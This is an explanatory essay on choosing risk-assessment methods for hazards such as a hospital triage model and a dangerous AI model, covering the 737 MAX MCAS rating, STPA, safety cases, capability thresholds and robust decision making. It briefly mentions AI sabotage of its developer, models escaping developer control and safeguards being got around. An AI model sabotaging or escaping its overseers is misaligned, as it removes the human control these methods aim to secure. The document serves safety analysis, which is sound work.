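Writing N independent versions of a program costs around N times as much as writing one, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), although AI has made each version much cheaper to write. For a hospital, the larger expense is probably testing a second model and training staff to use it. Knight and Leveson expected that few projects could afford complete duplication and that engineers would reserve it for the most critical functions. A hospital might therefore use a second model only for patients whom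 the first places at the back of the queue.

The provider can often reduce the risk of hospitals failing together at lower cost by staging its updates. It could send each update to ten hospitals first and wait a week before sending it to the rest, so that an update that fails quickly would disable ten hospitals rather than 1,000. After its outage, CrowdStrike adopted staged releases for the kind of update that had caused it. But for a security flaw like those in PHP, a week's delay would leave 990 hospitals exposed to a weakness that attackers already know about. The provider therefore needs separate rules for routine updates and urgent fixes, and the hospitals need staff who can still sort patients without the model.

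## Methods that do not rest on a single score

A hospital that expects its nurses to take over when the triage model fails is relying on them to notice the failure and know what to do. An assessor who assumes they will do so will give hazard C a lower severity, and readers of the register will not see that the score depends on the nurses. Boeing relied on pilots in the same way when it rated the flight-control software of the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes.

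### The software that Boeing rated "major"

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor, which measured the angle at which the air met the wing.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigators at the NTSB, reports that Boeing classed unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Aviation rules tolerate major failures 10,000 times as often as catastrophic ones. The rating also exempted Boeing from analysis that might have shown the rating was too low. AirInsight, an aviation news site, quotes an Indonesian finding that Boeing had to carry out two detailed kinds of failure analysis only for hazardous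 or catastrophic conditions.

The rating assumed that pilots would recognise the problem easily, correct it at once with their normal controls, and follow a procedure they had memorised. The House Transportation Committee (2020) found that federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. One of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, and described the result as "catastrophic". According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, the four-second figure was one reason the failure was rated "major".

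Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, but its engineers moved the simulated tail directly and left out the faulty sensor that could cause the movement. In real flights, a bad sensor also made the control column shake and set off airspeed and altitude warnings. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and all 189 people on board died. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault, switched off the automatic tail movement and landed safely. The severity of the fault depended on what the crew did, so no one could rate it by studying the software alone. In March 2019, 157 more people died on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302.

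Indonesia's accident investigators, KNKT, concluded that the assumptions about pilots were wrong even though they followed industry guidelines. Relying on one sensor had met every certification requirement. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the US and nine other aviation authorities, found that the approval process dealt well with separate design changes but poorly with their cumulative effects, how systems work together and human behaviour.

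Accounts differ on whether Boeing rechecked its rating after making MCAS more powerful. Aviation Week reports that Boeing failed to repeat its safety assessments. The NTSB reports that pilots re-evaluated the preliminary hazard assessments in a simulator and that the rating stayed the same.

### Looking for unsafe control actions

Systems-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, is a way to find such problems without estimating how often anything fails. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed it from the idea that accidents happen when a system's controls are inadequate, even if every part works as designed. The *STPA Handbook* teaches the method in four steps, which would look like this for the triage model:

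1. **Name the losses and hazards.** The loss is a patient who dies while waiting. The hazard is an urgent patient placed behind less urgent ones.
2. **Draw who controls what.** The provider updates the model, the model ranks the patients, and a nurse accepts or changes the ranking. The analyst also draws the feedback, such as the observations that tell the nurse a patient is getting worse.
3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** An instruction can be dangerous because nobody gives it, because someone gives it in the wrong situation, because it comes at the wrong time, or because it lasts too long or stops too soon. Here, the nurse might not move a deteriorating patient up the queue.
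4. **Work out why that could happen.** The screen might show only the first ten patients. An update might have changed the meaning of "priority 3". Five alarms might be sounding at once.

A list of failure rates would omit every cause in step 4, because none of them is a breakdown. The analyst turns each cause into a requirement. For example, the provider must not change the priority scale without the hospital's agreement, and the hospital must test its nurses with all the alarms on.

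Leveson's *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* compares STPA with official assessments of a Black Hawk helicopter and a naval vessel. The helicopter's assessors had rated several losses of information as improbable, partly because they assumed that crews would respond correctly. STPA analysts found realistic ways for each of these losses to occur. Their scenarios also included a communication breakdown like the one behind a 1994 friendly-fire accident, but this is weak evidence of foresight because the accident was already well known. The naval vessel's operators put it into service without acting on the STPA results, and within two months it collided with a nuclear submarine. Leveson thinks the cause sounds like a scenario the analysts had identified.

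She calls this evidence anecdotal, and she invented the method. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2019) is more even-handed. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues applied STPA and the older failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to a collision-avoidance system for cars. Both methods found almost all the same types of hazard, but STPA found more software problems and FMEA found more component failures. That is a reason to use STPA on software, but it doesn't show that FMEA is obsolete.

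STPA's main drawback is the expert time it takes. Someone has to learn how nurses actually use the screen, and a large system can produce hundreds of scenarios. STPA doesn't rank these scenarios, so a hospital with money for only three fixes has to choose them some other way. An analyst can also leave out a controller or draw the wrong feedback, just as an assessor can enter the wrong likelihood in a matrix.

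The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that apply STPA to AI, but warns that risk management for general-purpose AI is still young and that not every method will suit every developer.

### Replacing likelihood in the matrix

Leveson also proposes two changes for organisations that want to keep their matrix. They should rate hazards, such as "an urgent patient waits too long", instead of component failures, such as "the server stops". They should also replace the likelihood axis with the strength of the available controls. Her simplest ranking runs from best to worst:

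1. Designers can eliminate the cause.
2. Designers can make the cause rarer or keep it under control.
3. The system or its operators can detect the problem and limit the damage.
4. The only controls are training and procedures.

Suppose the cause is an update that changes the priority scale. An email from the provider to the nurses would get the worst rank as a control, and software that blocks any such update would get the best. An assessor can make this judgement while designers are still planning the product, before any failure data exist. It would also have drawn attention to the 737 MAX, which relied so heavily on its pilots.

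The new axis measures control over a hazard, though, which can differ from its likelihood. A hospital has almost no control over a meteorite hitting its server room, so this ranking would rate the meteorite as worse than a well-guarded fault that happens every week. Leveson acknowledges her assumption that stronger controls make a hazard less likely. She considers this safer than inventing probabilities or relying on old hardware failure rates, and for new software her view is reasonable.

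Ratings of control strength are still ordinal, so the objections to multiplying ranks apply to them too. In a project for NASA, Leveson's team combined such ratings into weighted averages to compare hundreds of designs for crewed space missions, which brought back the arithmetic that makes ordinary matrix scores unreliable. The ranking is more useful for spotting hazards whose only safeguard is someone's good behaviour.

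### Arguing that a system is safe enough

In a safety case, the people responsible for a system set out a structured argument, supported by evidence, that it is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the explosions and fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988.

Nobody could write an honest safety case for hazard D, a robot that kills a worker every two years on average. Suppose the warehouse puts the robot behind a fence with a gate that cuts its power. The case might then be built as follows:

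1. **Make a claim that could be false.** None of the 100 workers has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of being killed by the robot.
2. **Divide it into smaller claims.** Opening the gate always stops the robot, nobody can get in any other way, and nobody restarts the robot while someone is inside.
3. **Attach evidence to each.** This might be gate tests, an inspection of the fence and maintenance records.
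4. **Ask someone independent to break the argument.** The reviewer might learn that technicians bypass the gate switch because they can find a jam faster with the power on.

That discovery would defeat the main claim even if the gate had passed every test. But a reviewer given a score of 8 could not tell which assumption to challenge.

Stelling and colleagues describe the three kinds of argument that AI developers mostly use. A developer can argue that the model can't do the dangerous thing (inability), that safeguards would prevent harm even if it could (control), or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm (alignment). For hazard B, where the attacker is a person, the provider would depend mainly on inability or control. An inability argument can stop being valid even if the model doesn't change, because someone may connect the model to better tools.

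Ziosi and colleagues report that a few developers had begun using safety cases by 2025, but only for some risks. Google DeepMind included them in its safety framework, and Anthropic's policy called for similar "affirmative cases". In October 2025, Anthropic argued in a pilot report that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 model was very low but not negligible. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion, though not with all the reasoning. Some researchers want to go further and require an argument that the probability of catastrophe stays below a set limit for as long as a model is in use. Such an argument would need quantitative risk models, which are still at an early stage for AI.

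There is little direct evidence that writing a safety case makes a system safer. Industries that require safety cases have also changed their equipment, training and inspections, so the effect is hard to isolate. A bad safety case can do harm. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe.

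The main theoretical objection to safety cases is that someone whose job is to argue that a product is safe will look for evidence that it is. Ziosi and colleagues add that safety cases suit mature technology and are less valuable when dangers are numerous, ill-defined or hard to model. A provider can reduce the bias by paying a separate team to argue that the model is unsafe, but neither team can address dangers that nobody has thought of. A good case is also expensive to maintain, because each new version or tool may undermine one of its claims.

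### Acting when a model becomes capable enough

A threshold rule also avoids the dispute over hazard B's probability. The developer decides in advance which ability would make a catastrophe much easier to cause, tests each new model for it, and commits to a response if the model has it. For hazard B, the ability might be giving a novice enough help to produce a dangerous virus. A model that crossed this threshold would need stronger safeguards whether the probability of an attack was 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 500, so the developer would have to act even if the hazard was rated green. Like the severity-first reading of the AI Act, the rule considers the possible harm first.

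California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, contains a severity threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to one of two results in a single incident:

- death or serious injury to more than 50 people;
- more than $1 billion in damage to property.

The model must also contribute in one of the listed ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. Hazard B clearly qualifies, but a breakdown of the triage model would not, even if it killed thousands, because the list doesn't include ordinary malfunctions.

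SB 53 requires large developers to publish their own frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of those frameworks. It doesn't specify how probable a risk must be to count as "material" or how much risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation, which matters when a company has promised only to "consider" a pause.

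The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. More than two dozen companies had signed it by December 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. The code singles out four dangers: the kinds of weapons listed in SB 53, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers, usually in terms of capabilities, and decide whether each risk is acceptable.

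They must also leave a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues explain that it has to allow for tests that miss part of a model's ability, improvements after testing, and safeguards that someone gets around. The code still allows a matrix as a way of expressing a risk estimate, with "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high" as an example.

Companies' own frameworks differ in what happens at the top level. Bengio and colleagues compared the versions available in early 2026, including these:

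| Developer | Main dangers covered | Response at the highest level |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI that improves itself | Halt further development until safeguards meet the required standard |
| Meta | Biological and chemical, cyber | Stop development |
| Microsoft | Weapons of mass destruction, cyber, advanced autonomy | Further review and safeguards |
| Cohere | Malicious use, and harm in ordinary use such as illegal discrimination | Further safeguards adapted to the system and its use |

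Thresholds have changed what companies do. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models as a precaution, because tests triggered an early warning or couldn't rule out a dangerous capability. It is less clear whether this made anyone safer, since outsiders have rarely checked whether companies keep to their frameworks.

The written commitments are also weak by the standards of older industries. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and found scores from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores aren't simply due to the subject being new. The scores measure only written commitments, and a company might do more or less in practice.

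Some companies also judge a new model by how much it adds to the risk from what is already available. This makes sense for a single release, because withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already available. Over many releases, however, the baseline can rise. If the rule allows each new model to be 10% riskier than the last, ten releases could multiply the risk by about 2.6 without breaking it.

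### Why a capability says little about rights

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, call capability an imperfect proxy for risk. An attack also requires someone who wants to carry it out, the materials, and a way past the safeguards. Two equally capable models may pose very different risks if users can download one but must reach the other through a monitored service. Capability still matters for hazard B, because a model that can't help an attacker adds little to the danger.

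It is a much poorer guide to hazard A. The hiring tool wrongs disabled applicants because it judges them badly, and a test for dangerous skills wouldn't detect that. A more capable tool might discriminate less. The harm depends on who uses the tool, on whom, and whether anyone can correct its decisions. Hazard A also falls outside SB 53's definition, because its 4,000 victims a year suffer no physical injury or property damage and no single incident affects them all.

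Raman and colleagues therefore include discrimination among the dangers that need thresholds. For hazard A, a provider could set a limit on outcomes, such as the difference between the rejection rates of equally qualified disabled and non-disabled applicants. Exceeding the limit would trigger an investigation sooner than waiting for complaints would. But a provider that stayed just below the limit could still be breaking the law, so the limit can't replace a rights impact assessment. Ziosi and colleagues also report serious doubts about whether harms to rights can be translated into this kind of measure at all.

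### Testing options against many futures

Thresholds and safety cases don't help much when people disagree about the future but have to choose between several plans. In robust decision making, which analysts at the RAND Corporation developed in the early 2000s, people start with the plans and look for one that does reasonably well across many possible futures. They don't have to agree first on how probable each future is.

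Suppose the provider of the model in hazard B can release it for anyone to download, offer it through an online service with filters, or withhold it. Releasing it for download would save 1,000 lives a year through better medicine, and the filtered service would save 900, because the filters block some useful research. All these figures are invented.

1. **List what nobody can settle.** Without filters, the chance of an attack might be 1 in a million, 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 500 a year. An attack might kill 100,000 people or a million. The filters might stop none of the attacks, half of them or 90%.
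2. **Try every plan in every combination.** There are 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 futures. For each, the analyst subtracts the expected deaths from the lives saved.
3. **See where each plan does badly.** Here, "badly" means saving over 100 fewer lives a year than the best plan for that future.
4. **Improve the plan and test it again.**

| Plan | Does well in | Does badly when |
|---|---|---|
| Release for download | 15 of 18 futures | The chance of an attack is 1 in 500 and it would kill a million people |
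| Filtered service | 17 of 18 futures | The same is true and the filters stop nothing |
| Withhold | 2 of 18 futures | Any of the other 16 futures comes about |

The experts don't need to agree on the probability, because the filtered service does well in all but one of the futures. The provider could also use the table to improve the service, by paying outsiders to attack the filters every month and suspending the service if they keep getting through. It couldn't suspend a model it had released for download, because it can't recall the copies. A likelihood and severity score wouldn't have revealed this advantage of the filtered service.

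The best evidence for the method comes from water planning. In a 2012 US government study of the Colorado River, analysts tested ways of managing it in thousands of possible futures. They found that Lake Mead, the largest reservoir in the country, was in most danger if the river's long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and its flow averaged below 13 million during an eight-year drought. Managers could watch for those conditions without agreeing on a climate forecast.

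There is no comparable experience with AI. Ziosi and colleagues consider the suitability of such decision methods for frontier AI largely untested. Bengio and colleagues' table of example methods includes STPA, safety cases, thresholds and risk matrices, but not robust decision making. The river study also had a well-tested simulation of how its system behaves, which an AI developer lacks. Building one takes specialists and time, and a poor simulation would give the wrong answer in all 18 futures.

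Doing well in 17 of 18 futures also doesn't mean a 94% chance of success, because the analyst chose which futures to include. Adding a dozen in which attacks are very unlikely would make downloading look almost as good as the filtered service. The analyst should therefore publish the list of futures and let critics add their own. The limit of 100 lives is also a choice. Under minimax regret, the provider would instead withhold the model, because withholding falls short by at most 1,000 lives a year, compared with 1,100 for the filtered service.

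### Which method suits which hazard

These methods serve different purposes, so an organisation may need more than one for the same hazard. The provider in hazard B might use a threshold to decide when to act, a safety case to justify a release, and robust decision making to choose how to make it.

| Type of hazard | Most useful method | Information needed | Use for a matrix beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
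| Familiar accidents, such as hazard D | Expected harm, with a safety case for the redesigned machine | Accident records, test results and maintenance logs | Yes, for a first sorting of many hazards |
| Software that people must supervise, such as hazard C in one hospital | STPA | Who controls what, what feedback they get, and how they work in practice | Yes, to put the fixes in order, with strength of controls in place of likelihood |
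| Failure of many copies at once, such as hazard C nationwide | STPA of the update process, with an estimate of joint failures | Which sites run which version, and the cause of each past failure | Only if the joint failure has its own row |
| Diffuse violations of rights, such as hazard A | Rights impact assessment, with limits on measured outcomes | The rights and groups affected, the number of victims and the remedies open to them | Yes, to decide what to examine first, but not to accept a violation |
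| Rare catastrophes, such as hazard B | Capability thresholds and a safety case, with a quantitative risk model or frequency-number curve where the estimates allow | Tests of the model and its safeguards, and ranges of expert estimates | Only as an index to the fuller analysis, never to dismiss the hazard |
| A choice between plans when experts disagree | Robust decision making | The available plans, the disputed assumptions and a simulation that links them to outcomes | No, because a matrix rates hazards and doesn't compare plans |
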